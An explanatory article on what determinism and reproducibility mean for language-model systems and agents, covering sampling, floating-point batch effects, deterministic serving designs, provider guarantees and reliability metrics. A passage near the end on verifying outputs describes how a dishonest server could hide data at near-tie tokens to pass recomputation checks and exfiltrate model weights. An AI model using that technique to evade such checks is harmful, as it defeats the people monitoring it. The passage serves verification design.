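# What determinism and reproducibility mean in AI systems: model outputs, decisions and actions

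## What do "deterministic" and "reproducible" mean for an AI system?

A system is deterministic if it gives the same result whenever all the stated inputs and conditions are the same. It is reproducible if running it again under stated conditions gives a matching result, by a stated rule for what counts as a match. For an ordinary program, such as one that sorts a list, the two properties are nearly the same, since running it twice on the same list gives the same sorted list.

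In systems built on large language models (programs that generate text piece by piece from learned probabilities), determinism and reproducibility do not always go together, and "deterministic" has several meanings. A vendor who uses the word may mean that the model returns the same text to the same prompt, that the system can only pick from a short list of actions, or that staff can trace every action it took. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two, so a buyer or an auditor needs to know which one the vendor means.

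### Determinism depends on what counts as an input

In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one value to each input. If f(3) is 10 today, it will be 10 tomorrow. A deterministic program computes such a function. Whether a program is deterministic depends largely on what one counts as an input.

Computer Things' *Five Kinds of Nondeterminism* (2025), an essay by a teacher of formal specification, illustrates this with a few lines of code. A program that returns a random number gives a different answer on each call. If the caller instead supplies a seed, the starting value for the procedure that generates the "random" numbers, the program returns the same decimal every time it receives the seed 3. The number generator hasn't changed, but the seed is now an input to the program instead of being set inside it. Similarly, a program that reads a thermometer is deterministic if the temperature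 counts as an input and nondeterministic if it doesn't.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, lists four statements about language models that sound contradictory but are all true. Some low-level routines that run on graphics chips are non-deterministic. The routines a language model uses to compute its output are deterministic. A server running the model can also be described as deterministic. Yet the server's users get non-deterministic results. This is because the server's input is the whole set of requests it is processing at that moment. The same set always yields the same outputs, but each user sees only their own request, so server load can change their result even when they send the same request again.

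Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems. "Model" here means any description of how a system behaves, not a language model. Whether a description is deterministic depends on how one defines the inputs and the behaviour, and defining the behaviour requires an observer. So the question "is this chatbot deterministic?" has no answer until someone specifies the inputs, the outputs and the observer.

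Engineers can treat the code around a language model as a deterministic program by counting the model's output as one of its inputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this in its method for finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong. It treats the call to the language model as the only non-deterministic input that cannot be eliminated. The method records what the model returned and then re-executes the ordinary code around it.

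### Four things people call "non-deterministic"

The complaint that AI is non-deterministic covers at least four situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One source of variation is random sampling, in which the program draws a random number and acts on it. Nearly all random numbers in computing are pseudo-random, meaning that a deterministic procedure generates them from a seed. An engineer who records the seed and controls everything else can therefore get the same draws again.

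A system's output can also vary because it depends on an unseen condition, such as server load or a database row that someone edited between two runs. This can happen even if nothing in the program is random. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, so someone has to find the condition and either hold it constant or record it.

"Deterministic" has a third, technical use among people who write specifications, which describe what a system may do. Computer Things recounts a consulting job on a machine that received a message, ran it through a complicated workflow and ended in one of three states. The message's content completely determined the final state, but the specification was non-deterministic. It allowed any of the three states because the details did not matter at that scope. This was useful because a safety property that holds for all three states still holds when a bug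 sends the machine to the wrong one of them. This kind of reasoning ignores probabilities, so a crash that the specification permits counts as possible however rare it is.

In *Taming the Power of Nondeterminism*, Sirjani proposes describing AI components as choosing from a set of possible actions. Engineers would then refine this description by narrowing the set step by step while preserving the required properties. One way to refine it is to assign probabilities to the choices.

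Finally, people say "non-deterministic" when they mean that they cannot predict what the system will do. Dahbura's talk *Undeterminism and the AI Uncertainty Principle*, given at a workshop on the formal verification of machine learning, discussed this difficulty and offered the separate word "undeterminism". Dahbura says that people apply machine learning to problems so complex that nobody can know in all cases what the system will do. This unpredictability has little to do with whether repeated runs give the same output. In *The Term "Non-Deterministic" and LLMs*, Bakshi (2025) ran a small model (135 million parameters) a hundred times on one prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and got the same text every time. Bakshi suggests that people often use the word to mean that they do not know which prompt will produce the output they want. Repeating one prompt does not settle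 that, because it does not show what a slightly different prompt would produce.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Researchers struggled to agree on terms for repeating earlier work well before AI agents existed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, and its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines three terms. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can obtain the same result using the original authors' artifacts, such as their software and data. Replicability means that an independent group can obtain the same result using artifacts it developed entirely by itself.

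Until 2020, ACM used "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (ACM, 2020) explains that ACM swapped them on the advice of a standards organisation, to match the usage of other sciences. ACM left older papers as they were, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 certifies what ACM now calls reproduction.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that disciplines used the terms in "sometimes contradictory ways". It defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent computational results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. These definitions depend on whether the data are new, whereas ACM's depend on who does the work and whose materials they use. By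 ACM's definitions, a company that runs its own agent ten times on one support ticket has tested repeatability, even if its report uses another term.

Applying the Academies' definition also means deciding how closely results must match to count as "consistent". For many computations the Academies expect near bitwise agreement, but the rule for generated text can be much looser. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for verifying the behaviour of AI agents, lets a developer commit to one of three grades: full (the replayed output is identical), statistical (a character-match score reaches a threshold) or none. The proposal sets the threshold at 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. It reports an average score of 0.114 between outputs from different providers' models and describes this as well below the threshold. But 0.114 is above the prose threshold, so two texts with that score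 would count as a reproduction even if they came from unrelated models.

The stated conditions need checking as much as the matching rule. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed thousands of recorded runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. For one provider's models, the logs recorded a temperature (a randomness setting, explained below) of zero, but the requests had omitted the setting, so the results describe the provider's default. Anyone repeating the experiment from those logs would have set the temperature to zero and run a different experiment. Khatchadourian also cautions that agreement across a finite number of runs, observed under specified conditions, does not prove that all future runs will agree.

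### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model works in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then selects one token and appends it to the text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens for a support agent: look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask for clarification (0.142) and deny the request (0.019). Greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero, always takes the most probable token, which here is looking up the order. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the agent escalates about one time in five. Before the draw, the decoder divides every score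 by the temperature T, and the probability of token i becomes exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens, where z is the score. At T = 0.5 the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.453. A seed fixes the sequence of pseudo-random draws, so the same probabilities with the same seed give the same token. Users do not always have these controls, and *Causal Agent Replay* notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

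An agent is a system that turns a model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The action is often a tool call: a request by the model, with arguments, that the surrounding software run a function such as a database query or a payment. Hydari and Iqbal write one round of this as a loop:

S → Y → A → O → S′

The state S includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools and the relevant facts about the outside world. The model generates an output Y, a sequence of tokens, from S. Ordinary software parses Y into an action A. The environment returns an observation O, such as an order record, which depends on both A and the contents of the database at that moment. The software then updates the state to S′, and the next round begins.

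Sampling enters at Y, and the tutorial writes that step in two ways. Simplified a little, they are:

Y ~ D(P(· | S))

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

P(· | S) stands for the model's token probabilities given the state, D for the decoding procedure, and R for the internal state of the random number generator. The tilde means "is drawn from". Both lines describe the same software, but in the first the output is a random draw, while in the second R is included in the inputs and the output is a function of them.

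The second line holds only if the model's weights, its exact input text, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment also stay fixed. Under these conditions, Hydari and Iqbal prove the claim by induction. Two copies of the model that start from the same text and the same R compute the same probabilities, make the same draw and select the same token. Each copy appends that token, so the texts still match, and both generators have advanced by the same amount. The same argument therefore applies to every later token.

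It applies to Y alone, however. A seed cannot stop a web page from changing or a payment service from timing out. The tutorial therefore sorts variation by the layer at which it enters:

| Layer | What can differ between runs | What would hold it still |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The random draw of each token | The same model, text, decoder settings and random state |
| Model computation and serving | The token probabilities themselves | Control over software versions, numerical routines and the grouping of requests; a seed is usually not enough |
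| State and context | Retrieved documents, memory, the assembled prompt, the list of tools | Freezing the text that the model receives |
| Parsing and orchestration | Parser rules, validation, retries, timeouts | Fixed rules, versions and timing, where the operator controls them |
| Tools and environment | Live databases, web pages, the clock, users' replies | Snapshots or recorded tool results |
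| Workflow | The refund, report or customer routing that results | No direct control; the operator traces and measures whole runs |

The last row, on workflow, does not quite fit with the others because it describes a consequence of variation. Hydari and Iqbal themselves separate sources of variation from manifestations and consequences. A sampled token is a source, a changed tool call is a manifestation, and a changed refund decision is a consequence. The row's practical point still holds, since an operator who looks only at the final refund cannot tell which of the other five layers produced the difference.

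### Three levels, on one refund

For example, a customer-support agent similar to the one in the tutorial might be allowed only to look up an order, refund up to $100, or escalate the case to a person. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked.

Comparing runs at the model level means comparing the tokens or probabilities the model outputs for a given input. Suppose the model apologises for "the kettle" in one run and "your damaged kettle" in another, then makes the same tool call for a $60 refund in both, and the payment goes through each time. The runs differ only at the model level, and the difference wouldn't matter to the customer.

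The decision level concerns which option the system chose and which others it could have chosen. Suppose one run requests the $60 refund and the other escalates to staff. The two outputs may differ by only a few tokens, but one customer has the money and the other is still waiting.

The action level covers what the system carried out and whether anyone can trace it. Suppose both runs request the same $60 refund, token for token. In the first, the payment service credits the customer once. In the second, the service credits the customer but its confirmation arrives too late, so the agent's software treats the request as failed and retries, and the customer receives $120. The same decision has led to different executed actions, and the second run's total exceeds the $100 limit although no single request did. A log that recorded only "refund $60" would be identical for both runs.

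Khatchadourian reports a similar case. In three runs, an agent handled the same synthetic data record, which contained a negative trade price, and the recorded decision was "quarantine" each time. The agent also called a simulated tool for escalating to a human, but only in the first run. The records do not show whether that escalation completed. The matching decisions may not all have come from the model, because the test software filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's text, and the logs do not distinguish those defaults from real answers.

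If the parser and its rules stay the same, identical outputs give identical decisions, because the parser is ordinary code. Different outputs can also give the same decision, as with the two apologies. There is no guarantee in either direction between decisions and actions, because the payment service also affects what happens.

At the decision level, two properties are easy to confuse. The first is that the agent makes the same choice on every run, such as refunding the cracked kettle. The second is that, whatever the model outputs, the agent can only take permitted actions, which here are looking up an order, refunding up to $100 and escalating. An agent that pays out $5,000 on every run has only the first property, and one that chooses at random between a permitted refund and escalation has only the second. Repeated runs provide evidence of the first, but establishing the second requires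 examining the code between the model and the payment service.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, formally define both properties for regulated software development. They write π(y) for the properties of a result y that later steps use. Two results y and y′ are process-equivalent when π(y) = π(y′), even if the underlying code or text differs. A check at the end of the step accepts a result when π(y) satisfies conditions fixed before the run. Equivalence corresponds to the recurring choice, and acceptance to the permitted set. The conditions may admit several results that are not equivalent to one another, which Mandl and colleagues regard as a question of robustness, not a failure of control. That is reasonable for two working versions of a program, but it may be less reasonable when two customers have the same cracked kettle and one is refunded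 while the other is kept waiting.

The three levels are a way of sorting usage, not a standard. Hydari and Iqbal use four: computation, model output, agent action and workflow. They treat a different tool call as a difference in agent action, whereas the three-level scheme treats a tool call as a decision until the software carries it out. Khatchadourian reserves "decision" for the final label on a case and compares tool calls separately, by the set of tool names, their order, their arguments and their results. Two runs that call the same tools in the same order can still end in different labels. Mandl and colleagues use only two categories, technical non-determinism and non-deterministic process behaviour.

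arc42, a quality model for software architecture, looks at the system from outside and defines determinism as the same externally observable behaviour under the same inputs and initial conditions. Engineers can achieve this at system level, it adds, even when the model's internals are probabilistic. It also lists two senses that discussions of language models tend to leave out: a consistent order of events, and temporal determinism, which means responding within specified time bounds. An agent that issues the kettle refund in two seconds on Monday and in four minutes on Tuesday could match itself token for token and still fail the temporal requirement.

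## Why does a model answer the same prompt differently, and what does it cost to prevent this?

A model usually answers the same prompt differently because of sampling, which can make two answers differ as early as the first word. Many products need that variety, but a developer who doesn't want it can set the temperature to zero or fix the seed.

Repeating the random draws is harder on a shared server than on a laptop. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and a request's position in the batch may change as others finish. If all the requests take their random numbers from one stream, a new request can take a number that an existing request would have received. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a design for deterministic serving, prevents this by giving each request its own random state.

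*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, used by SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers. For each token in the vocabulary, SGLang computes a random-looking number from the seed and adds it to the token's score. It then picks the token with the highest total. The same scores and seed always give the same token, and if the added numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen as often as it would be under ordinary sampling.

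Both methods rely on the model computing the same scores on every run. On most servers the scores differ slightly between runs, so outputs vary even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In an example from Thinking Machines, a computer that keeps only three digits adds 1,230 and 23.4 and stores 1,250 instead of the exact sum, 1,253.4. Computers round like this after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

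An extreme example uses 1e20, which is computer notation for 1 followed by twenty zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Double-precision numbers hold about 16 significant digits, and 1e20 + 0.1 needs 22. In the first line, the computer therefore rounds the sum in brackets back to 1e20, and the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1. Thinking Machines also added eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

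Language models usually compute with fewer digits, which makes their rounding errors larger. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three number formats. FP32 keeps 23 binary digits after the leading 1, FP16 keeps 10, and BF16, a common choice for language models, keeps 7. FP32 stores the number 1.00012 with an error of about 0.00000004, while BF16 rounds it to 1.

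### From a busy server to a different answer

A program that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so rounding alone doesn't make results vary. Something must be changing the order of the additions.

A common explanation is that GPUs, the chips that run most language models, have many cores working in parallel. If each core added its share to a running total as soon as it finished, the order of the additions would depend on which cores were fastest. Yuan and colleagues give this kind of explanation, in which the scheduling of parallel threads sets the order.

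Thinking Machines quotes their account and argues that it misses the real cause. Its test multiplies the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and the results are identical down to the last bit. In some GPU operations, the order of the steps depends on which core finishes first, but a language model typically uses none of these when it computes an output. Either one core computes a whole sum, or several cores compute parts of it and the software combines the parts in a fixed order. This is why Thinking Machines can call the server deterministic even though some GPU routines are not.

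Yuan and colleagues' measurements do not settle the disagreement, because the runs they compare differ in batch size, number of GPUs or type of GPU. An experiment in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) supports Thinking Machines' explanation. The researchers ran a small model, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the techniques that servers use to speed up processing. Its outputs did not vary, although they should have if the timing of the cores were the cause.

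On a real server, the number of requests in a batch changes with load. The routines that run on the GPU, called kernels, divide their work differently for small and large batches to keep all the cores busy. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a kernel that has to add a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the batch contains only this row, the kernel splits it between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When there are plenty of rows, each core takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

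Suppose a is 100, the other three numbers are 0.4 each, and the computer keeps three digits. Splitting the row into pairs gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Adding from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. The row is the same in both cases, and only the number of neighbouring rows has changed.

Thinking Machines shows the effect on a real GPU by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, so single products reach a million, and the two results for the row differ by as much as 1,669. The differences inside a language model are far smaller. They arise because the kernels lack batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result can depend on how many other requests are processed with it. Gond and colleagues point out that the content of the other requests doesn't affect the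 result, so no information leaks between users. According to Thinking Machines, servers that use other kinds of processor have the same problem.

A tiny change in a score matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs on the same question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so it chose "have". BF16 is coarse enough that rounding could explain these shifts. The first pair of probabilities implies a gap of 0.125 between the two scores, and the second implies almost none. In the range from 16 to 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so if the scores lay in that range, the gap changed by a single rounding step.

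Once one token differs between two runs, the model continues each run from a different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens of output each. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but almost none did after the first mismatch. This is partly because they compared the texts position by position, so one extra word shifts everything after it.

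In a larger test, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 235 billion parameters, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the answers differed only in wording at that point. When Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

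### How much outputs vary at temperature zero

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test scores. They tested four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used greedy decoding and ran each test in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its outputs diverged at some point for over 90% of the problems in BF16, but for only 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across the configurations in BF16. On a smaller set of competition problems, the standard deviation was 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The paper's headline figure of "up to 9%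 variation in accuracy" comes from this smaller set, which has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. That is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models that differ by a few points on this set.

Averaging many sampled answers reduces this variation. In BF16, the standard deviation of the same model's average score on the competition set across configurations was still 1.7 points with 16 sampled runs per problem, but fell to 0.4 with 64. Yuan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to sample many times and report error bars, or to use FP32 if they can do only one greedy run. They did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

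People who use a model through a company's servers can't see the batch size or the hardware. Atil and colleagues tested five models that were current in 2024, including GPT-4o, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each set ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some sets, the best run scored 5 to 15 points higher than the worst.

The paper also reports a gap of up to 70% between best and worst possible performance. Later papers, including *CORUN*, mistakenly cite this as a gap between observed outcomes. Atil and colleagues calculate the best possible score by counting a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst by counting it as wrong if any run got it wrong. For Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, the two scores are 75% and 3%, but no single run needs to have scored either. The median run scored 31.5%.

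Atil and colleagues also separated the wording of a response from the option it selected, which is roughly the distinction between the model level and the decision level. On a logic task, GPT-4o selected the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, although its full text was identical for only 36.8%. On college mathematics, it selected the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and no question got identical text in all ten. Longer outputs varied more, which fits the near-tie explanation, since a longer text has more points where two tokens can nearly tie.

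Explanations for why hosted models vary are still partly guesswork, because outsiders can't inspect the servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes an experiment that generated 1,000 responses to one prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini, using identical seeds. Most tokens were the same every time, and the responses branched only at certain positions. When the researchers repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the responses varied much less. This suggests that the hosting is responsible, but the comparison can't prove it because the two tests used different models as well as different servers.

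### What the remedies cost

An operator could process each request alone, so that the batch size never changes. Gond and colleagues say this makes a server far slower, because batching keeps the GPU fully occupied. Another option is to use higher precision, but according to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. They propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 only when they are used in a calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Up to 3.4% of outputs still diverged, because higher precision makes a changed token less likely but not impossible.

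**Batch-invariant kernels** add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which removes the cause of the variation. The hardest operation to fix is attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four groups of 250 when four cores are free and into fewer groups when the server is busier. A batch-invariant kernel uses a fixed group size, such as 256, so it always divides them into three groups of 256 and one of 232.

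Thinking Machines timed its kernels on Qwen3-8B, a smaller model than the one in the Feynman test, using a single GPU. Completing 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with standard vLLM (another open-source serving program), 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. vLLM and SGLang have since added batch-invariant modes.

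Later measurements found larger slowdowns in some cases. Thinking Machines estimated that its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than the chip maker's own routine. Gond and colleagues compared the same kernels on a different set-up and found a peak speed 63% lower. In whole-system tests, they found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its standard mode. The mode applies to the whole batch, so when one of 11 running requests needed deterministic output, all 11 had to use the slower kernels and speed fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

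**LLM-42** is Gond and colleagues' response to that problem. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and holds them back until it has checked them:

1. The server generates a fixed number of candidate tokens, say three.
2. It feeds the last confirmed token and the three candidates through the model again in a single pass. This pass always has the same size, so it always adds in the same order.
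3. If the pass yields the same three tokens, the server releases them, together with a fourth that the pass has computed.
4. If the second candidate doesn't match, the server releases the first candidate and the pass's own version of the second. It discards the third and continues from there.

The server also replaces its stored intermediate results for these tokens with those from the checking pass, since small differences could change a later token. Requests that don't need deterministic output skip the check. With one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in the standard mode.

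CORUN, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size fixed. It processes each new prompt by itself, then generates the answers in a batch of 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result in any place as long as the batch size stays the same, so CORUN can keep using these faster kernels. In one generation step with 32 requests, standard vLLM took 19.4 milliseconds, vLLM's batch-invariant mode took 88.4 and CORUN took 32.6. The padding wastes computation when few requests are active. With only one, CORUN became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places.

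Zhao and colleagues prove that their method works under stated assumptions, but their test was short. For each of three models, they ran 32 prompts individually and then together, generating at most eight tokens per prompt. But the answers in the Feynman test did not differ until token 103. However, the CORUN test compared both the chosen tokens and their probabilities, and both matched exactly. This is stronger evidence than matching text alone, because small differences in probability normally appear long before a token changes.

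**Tree-based kernels** prevent variation caused by changing the number of GPUs. Operators often split a model across several GPUs, each of which computes part of a sum, so changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition even if the kernels are batch-invariant. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) fix the order with a tree, adding numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The pairings stay the same whichever GPU does the work. They ran Qwen3-8B on competition problems with fixed seeds in 12 configurations, using one, two, four or eight GPUs and three batch sizes. Standard kernels gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem, batch-invariant kernels gave 7.87, and tree-based kernels combined with batch-invariant ones gave 1.

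The published costs have different baselines:

| Design | Measured result | Compared with | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines) | 42 seconds instead of 26 | Standard vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one GPU |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (Gond and colleagues) | 24–36% lower throughput | Standard SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 GPUs |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode (Zhao and colleagues) | Up to 74% lower throughput | Standard vLLM | Three large models, up to 256 requests at once |
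| Tree-based plus batch-invariant kernels (Zhang and colleagues) | 22–63% longer response time | Standard BF16 | Qwen3-8B, four H20 GPUs, batches of 64 |
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | 2% lower throughput | Standard SGLang | One deterministic request in 11 |
| CORUN (Zhao and colleagues) | 15–324% higher throughput | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Three large models, up to 256 requests at once |

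CORUN's percentage is a gain only relative to a slowed-down system. If a server's throughput falls from 100 requests a minute to 26, it has lost 74%. Restoring it to 100 is a gain of 285%, although the server is no faster than it was originally.

The two teams that tested LLM-42 with every request deterministic also reached different conclusions about its speed. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, and the server recomputed at most 11% of the tokens. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In their tests, the server discarded 18% of the candidate tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45% with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a small numerical change in such a model can send a token to a different sub-network, which changes the calculation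 itself. Each team was comparing its own design with rival ones, and the two used different models and software, so an operator would need to test the candidates on its own traffic. Zhao and colleagues do recommend LLM-42 over CORUN when few requests need deterministic output or when load is unpredictable.

Gond and colleagues suggest that these costs may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic serving for debugging and verification. Developers also use it in reinforcement learning, where they adjust a model's weights according to how good its answers are. One program usually generates the answers while another calculates the adjustments, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

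When Zhang and colleagues made the two programs agree exactly, a small model they were training scored 73% on school mathematics problems, compared to 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with standard kernels. In Thinking Machines' experiment, training collapsed partway through without a correction for the mismatch. It ran smoothly when the two programs' numbers matched exactly, but also when a statistical correction was used, so exact agreement isn't the only solution.

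### What must stay fixed, and what providers promise

All these methods work only under stated conditions. Zhao and colleagues define a contract under which a request with the same prompt, seed and sampling settings gets the same output regardless of other running requests, its position in the batch or when it arrives. The contract requires the same model weights, hardware, software and division of the model across GPUs. It doesn't cover a change of chip, kernel version or number format. Tree-based kernels remove the need to keep the number of GPUs the same. None of the methods helps if the input text changes, as it often does in an agent.

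A customer of a hosted model controls few of these conditions. In its 2023 guide to the seed setting, OpenAI promises a "best effort" at repeatable sampling and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Each response includes a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration, which OpenAI expected to change a few times a year. If the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match, the outputs should be "mostly" identical. Microsoft offers the same controls but is more cautious in its documentation, which describes some variation as "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

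The fingerprint is useful mainly for warning the customer that the servers have changed. Even if the fingerprint is the same, the batch size may have varied, which neither company promises to prevent.

These controls may be going away. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a customer reports that OpenAI has marked the seed setting as deprecated in its older programming interface and left it out of the newer one. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, so its experiment ran the model three times on 43 software requirements to see how much the results varied. For 33 of them, every run produced the same number of valid test cases, though the cases themselves could differ.

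Providers also withdraw models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that on 2 June 2026 the company notified developers using its older GPT Image models that it will remove them from its programming interface on 1 December. After that date, customers will be unable to repeat a request to those models, even if they have kept the prompt and all the settings.

### Checking an output by recomputing it

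Someone who has a model's weights can check a provider's claim that the model produced a given text. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this for an open model, but checking a closed model's output requires the provider's cooperation.

For an exact check, the checker must match all the conditions in the contract and use one of the deterministic designs. The checker runs the prompt again and compares the results bit by bit. A mismatch means that some condition was different. The provider may have used another model, changed the prompt or updated its software. Comparing probabilities is stricter than comparing text, because two slightly different versions of a model may still choose the same tokens in a short answer.

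If the checker can't match the conditions exactly, generating the text again is a poor test, because one near-tie early in the answer could make an honest provider's output look false. The checker can instead feed the prompt and the provider's text through the model together and check each token given the tokens that actually came before it. A changed token then counts as one discrepancy and doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. LLM-42 uses the same kind of pass for its own checks, and Gond and colleagues estimate that such a pass is typically 10 to 100 times more efficient than generating text.

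At temperature zero, the checker accepts a token if its score is within a set tolerance of the highest. Checking sampled text also requires the seed and the exact sampling method. With SGLang's method, for instance, the checker would add the same seed-based amounts to the scores and accept a token if its total is close enough to the highest.

The tolerance must be large enough to allow for differences between machines, but a larger tolerance also accepts more false outputs, such as those of a cheaper model that closely imitates the original. Although 4o-mini's responses branched, most tokens were the same every time, so a checker may need to allow for alternatives at only a few positions.

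At each of those few positions where the checker would accept either of two tokens, a dishonest server can still hide one bit of information in the text by choosing between them. If an answer has 20 such positions and the choices don't affect one another, about a million different texts would pass the check. This matters most when the check is meant to catch someone smuggling out a model's weights through its answers, because a thief could spread the data over a very large number of answers.

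## Does repeating the same output make a model reliable?

A server with batch-invariant kernels can return identical text every time it receives the same prompt, but that text may still be wrong. Similarly, a function could return 54 as the product of 7 and 8 every time it runs, although the correct answer is 56.

People who call a system "reliable" may mean that it repeats its outputs or that its outputs are correct. They may also mean that small changes in input don't change its outputs much (stability), or that someone can tell before a run how it will go (predictability). A system can have one of these properties and lack the others.

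Repeatability alone guarantees little. A hash function, for example, turns data into a short code. If someone used one to answer yes-or-no questions, taking the last binary digit of the code as the answer, the same question would always get the same answer. But the answers would be right only by chance, changing one letter of a question could flip its answer, and nobody could predict the answers without running the function.

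A program that responds to "give me a prime number above 100" with a randomly chosen one is always correct but not repeatable. A coin toss gives the same odds however the question is worded, so it is stable but not repeatable or correct. If a translation program garbles every document over 50 pages, in a different way each time, its users can still predict the failure and avoid giving it long documents.

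Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure these properties separately. They run each task several times and score outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five. An agent that succeeds on three of the five scores 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability by comparing an agent's stated confidence with its results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, splits this into two questions: whether the system is right when it is confident, and whether its confidence separates successes from failures. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence meets only the first test, because its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. Rabanser and colleagues ask for the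 confidence rating after the agent has finished, so it can help a user decide whether to trust a result, but not whether to start the task.

### Why a repeatable model changes its answer when the wording changes

Determinism means that identical inputs produce identical outputs, but a reworded prompt is a different input. Changing the wording or spacing changes the tokens, which changes the numbers throughout the calculation, usually by far more than rounding does. Training makes a model more likely to treat equivalent questions alike, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that it will.

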